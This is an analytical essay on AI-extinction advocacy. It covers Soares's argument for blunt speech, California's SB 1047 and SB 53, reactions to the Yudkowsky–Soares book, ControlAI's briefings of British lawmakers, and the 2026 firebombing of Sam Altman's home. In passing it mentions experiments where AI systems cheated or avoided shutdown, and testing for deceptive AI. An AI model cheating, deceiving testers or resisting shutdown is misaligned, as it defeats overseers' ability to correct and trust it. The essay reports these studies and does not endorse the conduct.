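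The test works well for people checking their own sentences, because they know what they believe, but badly for accusing others. A critic who hears someone talk about bioweapons can't tell the second row from the third without guessing at the speaker's private beliefs, as Leahy and Alfour mistakenly did with Christiano.

A true answer can also leave out much of what an expert believes. Soares imagines an official asking how bad things look, and an expert answering that the risk might be 25 percent or 90. If the expert also thinks that the race is reckless and that the world would be better off stopping it, the official has heard only the uncertainty. In Soares's view, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely because humanity will change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

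Soares's demand covers only the content of what people say. In a footnote, he says a person can be courageous while telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me", stating the belief, and offering to work together where their interests overlap. A commenter noticed that his courageous examples all use "I", while the cowardly ones use phrases like "we can all agree" or "even if you think". The commenter thought the first kind puts less pressure on listeners, who can accept or reject the claim.

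Some readers wanted to go much further. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who believe in the danger should have the courage to call those who build AGI evil, and should ostracise them. Somebody brought up Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had already ordered the book, replied that Nazi comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Soares let people discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" could be a failure of courage, but discouraged debate about whether AI company employees are evil. His test gives him a reason to do so, because a speaker can name the danger plainly without judging anybody's character.

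An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable may have made the most courageous remark in that argument. He thought his work reduced the danger overall, but put the chance that it was "a horrible mistake" at around 25 percent. Soares is asking for this kind of admission. Miller dismissed the employee's defence of his colleagues as special pleading.

### One veto, two explanations

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which also required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

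When some friends were helping to draft the bill, Soares advised them to be much more explicit that AI could cause extinction and that preventing it would take strong regulation. After the veto, one of them told him he had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have become law.

Soares thought the bill had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, then also a senator, was saying that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, perhaps for the benefit of the firms already in it. He didn't blame them. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports. He called that mismatch "fishy" and thinks listeners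 can often notice it.

An outcome favors one explanation over another only if that explanation made the outcome more likely. Suppose you thought two explanations equally likely beforehand, and each gave a veto a 70 percent chance. After the veto, they would still be equally likely. Soares acknowledged that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

A milder bill would be a better test. If the drafter is right, its chance of being signed should be, say, 70 percent. If Soares is right that weak requests arouse suspicion, the chance should be more like 40 percent. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a signature would raise the probability of the drafter's from 50 percent to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 percent.

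California later ran something like this test. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which mainly makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This favours the drafter only modestly, because by then AI had advanced for another year and Newsom had a report from experts he had asked for advice after the veto.

Cruz and Vance are weak evidence for Soares's case, because neither had a say in whether a California bill became law. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares named no one, and answered that he had wanted a different kind of bill, openly aimed at the risk of extinction, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions.

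Soares also recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass, though he warned that this could be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend mostly agreed about the bill's chances of passing but disagreed about its purpose. The friend wanted a law, while Soares wanted officials to understand the danger. He thought SB 1047 had given officials the impression that nobody could talk about extinction and be taken seriously, and that annual reports would more or less solve the problem. Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law, which is a good reason to want a law even if nobody learns anything from it.

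The bill's mild wording didn't keep extinction out of the argument. Yann LeCun of Meta attacked the bill as the product of an illusion about existential risk. Its supporters therefore drew some of the criticism they would have faced for making the extreme case, without having made it. That partly supports Soares's advice, but it also shows that some opponents understood the fear behind the bill and rejected it.

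Soares and his friends also disagreed about later remarks by Cruz and Vance. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Vance, by then vice president, said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took both remarks as bad signs, but Soares thought they were good signs because the two men were at least thinking about the real danger. He may be right, but if a dismissive question counts as progress, it is hard to imagine what a politician could say about extinction that would be evidence against his view.

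### Five out of seven

Soares thought that the advance praise for the book was clearer evidence. He and Yudkowsky had not softened anything in it, and he was surprised by how well people responded. He was unusually open about whom they had asked:

| Group | Response |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (about seven) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
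| People with a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous people who got a cold email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many don't endorse books, but invited the authors onto their shows |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some gave private praise |

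Five of the seven, or 71 percent, praised the book strongly. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random, the true share of national security professionals who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent. He didn't pick them at random, and authors tend to approach people they think might say yes. But he reported all seven results, including the refusal, so he was not showing only the successes from a longer list.

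He gave no such count for the people with slight connections. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", and he admits he had probably forgotten some failures. Twenty endorsements from thirty requests would be much more impressive than twenty from three hundred, but readers can't tell from the book's cover how many requests were made.

One commenter complained that the praise had probably been heavily filtered. Soares replied elsewhere that it would have surprised him even if he had cherry-picked as hard as possible, because "You usually just can't find cherries like those." Five endorsements from serious people in national security, however he found them, are enough to refute the idea that no such person would put their name to such a book. But they don't show how a typical official would react, which someone preparing to meet a senator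 needs to know.

The results were worst among elected officials, who would have to pass a law. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly, and the campaign needed their public support. Perhaps they agreed with the book but were afraid to say so, which would fit Soares's view that people hide their beliefs about AI, or they may have just been polite.

The praise from national security professionals shows that some people respond well to a blunt argument, but a cautious book might have done as well or better with them. Nobody sent a gentler version to another seven such professionals for comparison. The drafter of SB 1047, whom Soares had been consulting about which names would impress Washington, said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window. But the drafter wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since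 what worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

Soares and Shlegeris also disagreed about why the window had moved. Shlegeris attributed the shift almost entirely to AI getting better. Soares said congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, which was part of why he proposed writing a book. He also credited experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down, and people who had spent years bluntly explaining the danger to officials. Both explanations could be true, and a list of endorsements can't show how much each contributed.

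### Whether people hold back

Shlegeris also objected to acting as if a belief is obvious when the listener doesn't share it. The listener may wonder whether you think they are an idiot, or whether you know how many people disagree with you, and may not feel free to ask why you believe it. He preferred to state his concerns plainly and signal which parts he expected to be harder to accept. For example, he treated the claim that AI is a huge deal as easier to accept than the claim that AI might want to take our stuff.

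Soares mostly agreed. He didn't want anyone to condescend or fake certainty, and said he had squeezed too much into the phrase "obvious and sensible". Another commenter, who disagreed with him about a great deal, suggested that people who don't share his pessimism could still work out which position they do hold with confidence, perhaps only that the risk is real and that society should do more about it, and then state it without embarrassment.

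Shlegeris also doubted that timidity was common. He didn't know anyone who spoke weakly to officials because they were torn between a 25 percent risk and a 90 percent one, and he thought the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would happily call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. Soares objected that even their sentence about mitigating "extreme risks" was a bit cowardly. If a car is heading for a cliff, he said, you shout "STOP" rather than suggest a talk about "gravity risks". This standard is so demanding that people who sincerely think the chance of disaster is 10 percent could look like cowards for using the normal word, "risk".

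A commenter whose estimate was about 25 percent held back for much the same reason as Greenblatt had in 2023, and wouldn't call for a stop without saying what kind he wanted. He cited leftists in Iran who argued that the Shah's regime had to end and then got something they had not wanted. Someone replied that people with this view often leave outsiders thinking they like the present course, when they would gladly stop if they could do it well. Nobody had called the commenter a liar, but he conceded that he had sometimes made this mistake and said he was now trying to be more consistent about saying he wished people just wouldn't pursue the present course.

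The clearest evidence that people hold back came from the LessWrong curator who featured the essay. The curator wrote that they had at times been more cautious than they now wished, and that the messages of caution prevailing then had "significantly contributed" to this. Earlier evidence for a chilling effect came mainly from people describing what they had seen others do, whereas the curator described their own silence and the reason for it. This is still only one person's testimony. The curator mentioned advice, not punishment, so it shows that discouragement can silence people even when nobody is punished. The curator also found Soares's argument only "moderately convincing", which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating to help him.

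Another commenter, who had helped write a report on AI, mostly in 2023, described fierce resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI". The commenter thought the drafter of SB 1047 had been right about 2023, when an author could push only so far before it became counterproductive. By 2025, in the commenter's experience, whole government offices took AGI seriously where at most one person had before. If so, the cautious advice was reasonable at first, but people kept giving it after it was out of date.

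Soares also claims that safer topics are often no more popular than the frightening one, extinction. Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI supported him with an example. The group had tried to recruit people who disliked AI for other reasons, and got the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, but nobody joined as a result. However, extinction scored far below job loss in the Social Change Lab's trial, which is evidence against Soares's claim, and one failed appeal to artists does little to offset that result.

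### How people who shared the worry reviewed the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the book had reached number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books and number 2 in Britain, with an average reader rating of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon. It later made the New York Times bestseller list. People who buy and rate a book with that title don't represent the general public, but many of them plainly weren't put off by the title.

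Reviewers were more divided. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis of technology and geopolitics, but granted that Yudkowsky was one of the first to take superintelligence seriously. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that all that matters about a claim like the book's is whether it is true.

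Clara Collier agreed, and judged that the book had not shown it. She worries about superintelligence herself, but in her critical review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), she says she cares more about whether the book's arguments are solid than about whether it raises awareness. She objects most to its treatment of fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. The book barely defends this idea, but in her view it needs the idea to show that humanity will get only one chance, because if progress is gradual, researchers can learn from their failures with weaker systems.

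Collier also says that "Details matter" because they lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring, and she thinks this only makes sense if their particular story is right. Someone who expects gradual progress would think the limit was very costly and threw out useful safety research.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the book's authors deliberately wrote a scenario in which the AI can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity, to show that their case doesn't need a fast takeoff. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft but get only one attempt, and failure is permanent. This is a fair answer to the claim that a single chance requires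 a sudden jump, but it doesn't settle how much the earlier practice would help, which is what most of the disagreement is about. Kraus also treated that question as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

None of this is policing. Collier told readers that the argument was bad and advised them to read the better version in Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, but she didn't ask him to stop making it. Harms thought she was wrong about both the details and the big picture, and asked her to explain her reasoning further.

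Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write a rival account of how AI might take over, came closer to asking for restraint. In *Book Review* (2025), he recommends the book but wishes it had spent less time on controlling chips and bombing the data centres of rogue states, because hostile critics like to quote that part. He accepts that any serious arms control treaty needs some threat of force, so his complaint is about emphasis. This is a mild request for message discipline, which the authors could follow without hiding anything they believe.

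Alexander also noted that moderates and MIRI both say what they honestly believe and claim not to adjust it for publicity, yet both "coincidentally" think their own message is better publicity. People deciding whether to be honest tend to believe that honesty will benefit them, and each side relies mostly on its own anecdotes.

### The quarrel over the title

Four days after publication, Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, defended the book's title in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He was annoyed by people who thought the authors had broken a norm by choosing it, and he sorted their complaints into three kinds. Some said the authors had exaggerated. He thought this was plainly false, because they had been writing for years that they believed the title's claim. Others said the authors were wildly overconfident and would damage the movement's credibility. He answered that they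 had made no obvious reasoning errors. He had most sympathy for the third group, who feared the public would hear only the most extreme and simplified view, and he told them to write up what they thought was true.

Raemon estimated only about a 60 percent chance that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, and about an 80 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. He pointed out that the book's claim is narrower than it sounds, because "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. People who expect understanding to improve a lot first therefore don't necessarily disagree.

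Ryan Greenblatt called this a "motte and bailey", meaning making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. He thought the authors clearly meant that everyone would die on the present course. He expected weaker AIs to give people huge amounts of help before anyone built a superintelligence, and thought those AIs, if trustworthy, might work out how to make their successors safe. Raemon accepted part of the criticism and agreed to edit his post.

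They also argued about the word "everyone". Greenblatt expected an AI takeover to kill most people, but put the chance that it would leave no survivors at perhaps 30 percent. Soares was happy to count some strange outcomes as death, such as an AI keeping creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves. The book's website compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend with a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save them. People talk that way in emergencies, and few would call it lying, but a reader who takes the title literally will be more certain than many of the book's allies think anyone should be.

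Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the book's title and thought its authors were unreasonably confident. He expected a claim of near certainty to put off many readers, when a risk above 20 percent would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. But he didn't think the authors had done anything wrong by saying what they believed, and he thought the book probably did more good than harm.

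An open letter that October gave his point some support. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It mentioned extinction only at the end of a list of possible harms, and its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. People can evidently support a policy close to the book's without sharing its certainty. It is unclear whether the signatories would have been as willing a month earlier, before the book's publicity.

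Greenblatt's position was harder to classify. He told Soares that his main reason for not promoting the book was that he was unsure whether making Soares and Yudkowsky more prominent representatives of the movement would help or hurt. This was a concern about them as spokespeople rather than about whether they were right. But he didn't ask them to stop, and declining to promote a book doesn't silence the people who wrote it, though the effect could be similar if everyone with influence declined for the same reason.

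Soares found it "surprising and sad" that so many people who shared his worry responded to the book with objections rather than relief that somebody had said the world should stop. He wanted them to add that they too found the situation insane. An Anthropic employee replied that this was a fair request for writing aimed at the public, but that LessWrong users could take their shared beliefs for granted and go straight to their disagreements. This seems right, although journalists and officials can read LessWrong too.

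Raemon went further and asked readers not to "awkwardly distance" themselves from the book over anything unimportant. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, objected that small disagreements add up and that people should keep track of them. Nesov was willing to support a cause while disputing its claims, but not to tone down the disputes. Raemon admitted that he had written the passage at five in the morning and wasn't happy with it. Once somebody pointed it out, he saw that his defence of people who speak bluntly had ended by asking their critics to speak less bluntly.

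Raemon made a better argument from history. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky and Soares had spent about eight years toning themselves down because people told them they were bad at public relations. By his account, they thought OpenAI had meanwhile co-opted effective altruists and started a race that made the danger much worse. Nobody knows whether any of this would have been prevented if MIRI had been more outspoken. But another request for moderation would not persuade them, since they believed they had already tried it.

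Raemon also used a version of the empty-field objection. He wrote that this was "the Yudkowsky version of the book" and that anyone who disliked it should find somebody who could write a better one. He thought that the irritating parts of a person like Yudkowsky are connected to what makes him effective, and that "You can't file off all the edges" without ruining the rest. His own praise for the book counts against this. He complained that Yudkowsky in live conversation often talks as if to idiots and doesn't listen, but said that the book doesn't have that fault. Alexander credited Soares with tempering his co-author. The book therefore lacked some of the irritating parts, and both Raemon and Alexander thought it was better as a result, although it still said that everyone would die.

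## ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

Soares drew his evidence for blunt speech from a dinner, a vetoed bill and a list of endorsements. ControlAI has spoken bluntly to several hundred politicians and counted how many agreed to support it. In December 2024, its staff, who had no contacts in Parliament, began emailing British lawmakers to offer briefings on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

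ControlAI calls this approach the Direct Institutional Plan. According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it has two steps. The first is to design policies that would stop superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second is to inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a position.

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, describes four steps for getting a person to act. ControlAI first gets the person's attention, using advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians. Then it gives them information, which for politicians means a briefing in person. The third step is persuading them to care, which Alfour says ControlAI skips because people who learn that they might all die don't need persuading. The last step is action, for which staff have to find something that politician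 has the power to do.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), Alfour argues that the experts who warned him about the Overton window had misdiagnosed the problem. They assumed that lawmakers would find talk of extinction absurd, and so would need to be approached tactfully and asked for less, but he found that most had never heard of superintelligence.

Alfour calls the cause of this mistake "the Spectre", by which he means a habit rather than a person or a conspiracy. People who worry about the danger find respectable things to do instead of telling others about it. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, for example, and a worried engineer can join a company's safety team. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible, but thinks that together these choices left the public and its leaders uninformed for ten years.

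Some of these people may disagree with Alfour about what works. He anticipates two other objections, that his results may apply only to Britain and that signing a statement isn't regulation. He calls both fair, then asks readers why they thought of those first. Many probably did because those objections are the obvious ones.

### What the lawmakers signed

Alfour reported that by February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 supported its campaign. The House of Lords had held two debates in January, one that started from extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's director, Andrea (2026), gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March, but that figure includes lawmakers from other countries, such as Canada and Germany.

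The fullest later account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the figure as "more than 125", so recruitment may have slowed.

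The text the lawmakers signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is milder than the briefings. It mentions extinction only when reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk as a priority. It states directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. lgonza rates signing as a high commitment, but a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep the party's manifesto promise.

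Signatories can also have very different hopes for AI. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that superintelligence is an existential threat. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and she defined success as including serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails. These aims are compatible, since the statement is favourable to specialised AI, but few people at MIRI would mention them together.

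### Thirty-five MPs

One critic, commenting on Alfour's essay, counted about 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 names. The critic doubted that this was impressive and searched for what five of the 35, picked at random, had said about AI. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres.

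With a sample of only five, one in five is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. But the share is also low in lgonza's own figures. The briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, so even if each came from a different person, only 16 percent of the 125 supporters had said anything in public beyond signing.

The critic also pointed to an early day motion from 3 February that called for limits on chatbots that pass as human or pose as therapists. MPs sign such motions to show support, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. This one had 33 MPs' signatures. The critic concluded that plenty of MPs dislike AI, so it is not hard to get 35 names on a statement against it. That may be true, but the comparison weakens Alfour's case less than the critic intended. The experts had told Alfour that politicians could not hear about extinction at all, and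 they were wrong if a statement that mentions it attracts as many MPs as a motion about children and chatbots.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. That figure includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while the total for its closest rival on speed, the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union, consists only of MPs. Counting MPs alone makes ControlAI look more ordinary:

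| Campaign | MPs signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, with somewhat more staff. lgonza would answer that ControlAI started from nothing on a subject most MPs had never heard of, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. This is a good answer, and it makes an ordinary rate respectable. The head of a French group that does similar work told the critic that the British results impressed them. The Big Ask's signatures were also easier to get, because they were on an early day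 motion.

### Doors, signatures and laws

People who cite these numbers tend to conflate three claims: that blunt talk of extinction doesn't prevent access to lawmakers, that it wins signatures, and, most ambitiously, that it changes the law.

The numbers support the first claim well. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and lgonza reports that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they attended one went on to sign. Nobody has published how many lawmakers ignored the emails or turned down a meeting, so the rate among everyone ControlAI approached must be lower, perhaps much lower. But the policy people Tyre described in 2023 were more afraid of poisoning the well, and there is little sign of that in Britain. The campaign's supporters include a former AI minister, and by September they had a bill before the Commons.

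The second claim is true if it means only that a blunt campaign collected signatures, but it is unproven that the bluntness won them. If all 160 meetings had been with people who didn't yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5 percent would give about 78 signatures. Roughly 47 of the 125 supporters would then have signed by email or before their meeting began, and some of those were probably sympathetic already. The rest may have signed because of the subject, or because someone met them and patiently explained something complicated. Alfour says ControlAI's earlier campaigns had unclear results and that results improved once it adopted the plan. But the plan changed both what staff said and how they reached people, and AI kept getting better during the same period.

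Nobody has compared ControlAI's campaign with a gentler version of it. ControlAI could write two briefings, one that opens with extinction and one about cyberattacks or model testing, and randomly choose which one to offer each lawmaker. The same staff would give both briefings and ask lawmakers to sign the same statement. ControlAI would have to count refusals both to meet and to sign, and check a year later who had spoken or voted. With 80 meetings of each kind, the trial would reliably detect only a gap of a little over 20 percentage points in signatures, but that would still be better evidence than anybody has now. However, campaigners who believe that lawmakers urgently need to hear about extinction will not be keen to withhold that message from half of them.

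ControlAI has got further with legislation than its critic expected in February, but it hasn't changed any laws. In March a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, that it would create new criminal offences, and that bills of this sort very rarely become law. The critic had guessed that no MP counted an AI takeover among their five main issues, but Sobel now looks like an exception.

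Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban and seek a global treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is more impressive than the 125 signatures because its signatories asked for something the government had never promised. If they all came from the 93 Westminster supporters, about three in four of those who had supported a vague statement were also willing to support a ban.

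The government declined, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made training the models illegal. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan had overstated copyright law, under which a developer who copies without a licence mainly risks being sued.

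One commenter on Alfour's essay had predicted this sort of difficulty. Attention and information may be enough to get a politician to sign something vague, the commenter thought, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires persuasion, which ControlAI skips. Alfour replied that he wants to build a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The amendment, the bill and the letter fit that description. Whether the series leads to a law depends on ministers, and industry has much better access to them. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

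### The case for testing and institutes

The critic's larger complaint was that Alfour had belittled work that might do more good. The critic thought the experts were wrong if they had told ControlAI to campaign about deepfakes, but that "the jury is still very much out" if they had told it to seek more support for better testing and for the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The critic noted that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Another commenter argued similarly that without years of research, companies could tell politicians that nobody knew whether AI was dangerous, and ControlAI would have less to put in its briefings.

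Events in November strengthened this argument. On the 30th, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had just sent him, which warned that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He attributed his intervention to the institute, to talks with the AI companies and to other leaders. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but did not propose a ban.

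Alfour had named government institutes as a central example of organisations that avoid talking about extinction, and had complained that a report by this one left the subject out. The passages Burnham read out don't mention extinction either. Their wording is very mild ("potentially significant consequences for harm"), and the prime minister acted on them within a day.

So cautious officials got a response from the top of government that ControlAI's supporters had not. An outside campaign can't easily copy them, because the institute belongs to the government and a prime minister expects to hear from it. Burnham also had other reasons to listen. He said more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, and nobody can say how much that briefing or a letter from 70 colleagues prepared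 him to take the warning seriously. The institute dates from 2023, when, according to Habryka, blunt public statements had finally got policy moving. The two kinds of work may well depend on each other, which is a reason for Alfour to be less scornful of the cautious kind.

### Alfour and his allies

Alfour was much less patient with his critics than his staff presumably are with MPs. He told the critic who had counted the signatures that they had made "errors at basic reading comprehension" and had probably been "triggered". Another commenter reminded him that he was arguing with his allies. The sympathetic reader who wanted more diplomacy also admitted that diplomatic posts on LessWrong sometimes get "ignored to death", so the essay's harshness may have won it some readers. The first critic remained unconvinced, reading the essay as calling everyone at a testing organisation morally corrupt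 and demanding evidence strong enough to support that charge.

Habryka made the most serious charge, that an earlier ControlAI campaign against deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) was misleading. He thought it exaggerated the harm and used cherry-picked statistics, and he guessed that ControlAI's real motive was to slow AI down. Alfour answered that deepfakes do make fraud and sexual abuse easier, that most people find the abuse abhorrent, and that the full arguments were in a report linked to the campaign page. He asked which passages exaggerated, and complained that Habryka had never sent him the case against the campaign.

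That is a reasonable answer about the statistics, since Habryka hadn't quoted any, but it doesn't address the motive. Alfour writes that ControlAI ran short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise" before it could afford to concentrate on extinction. A campaign like that fails Soares's test of courage, and Alfour's own 2023 definition of lying is stricter still. He comes close to admitting this when he says that ControlAI knows the Spectre from its own experience, and he might have been gentler with organisations that are still in the position his was in a few years ago.

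### Involving the public

Some people in the movement are comfortable with briefing lawmakers but think involving the public is dangerous. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with peers who hold this view in her 10 November 2026 post "Live disagreements with people around me".

ControlAI's experience gives her side a little support. About a quarter of its more than 200,000 mailing list subscribers are British, and they have sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails. lgonza credits these emails with five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails, which is a poor result compared with briefings. But lawmakers kept signing as the emails increased in the second half of 2025, so the emails don't seem to have put them off. However, polite emails from subscribers are very different from a mass movement.

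Other British campaigns had mixed results. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters before the 2024 election but got only modest engagement from politicians. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the Big Ask, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The People's Pledge also campaigned publicly for a referendum, and Britain held one. The result divided the country for years, which makes it a strong example for anyone who worries about bringing the public into an argument.

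## How opponents used the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and the movement's quarrels

A briefing for a lawmaker is unlikely to lead to violence, but a public warning may reach someone who is ready to hurt people. Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder and attempted arson, with possible sentences of 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026).

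Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes her accusing prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder" for political gain. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking for an unidentified woman who might have helped him.

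ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so in July no court had yet tested the prosecutors' allegations.

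### What the suspect had posted

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that he had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

Campaigners often urge each other to act, though this message sounds ominous now. If 500 people on a server had written something equally urgent and one of them later turned violent, a moderator who treated all of them as dangerous would have been wrong about 499.

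PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that the server was global and separate from her group's organising channels, and that the suspect had never had an official role. She also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views. A volunteer group can do little more to control its message, yet Elmore still faced questions about a firebombing when she arrived in Washington for a peaceful demonstration. A group has much less control over who reads its warnings or joins a public chat than over who speaks for it.

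Moreno-Gama had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group whose members have been arrested for blocking the doors of AI companies. By Stop AI's account, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Hardly anyone who objects to policing spokespeople would object to that rule. It kept talk of violence off the forum but, if the charges are true, did not dissuade him from violence.

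### What critics asked for

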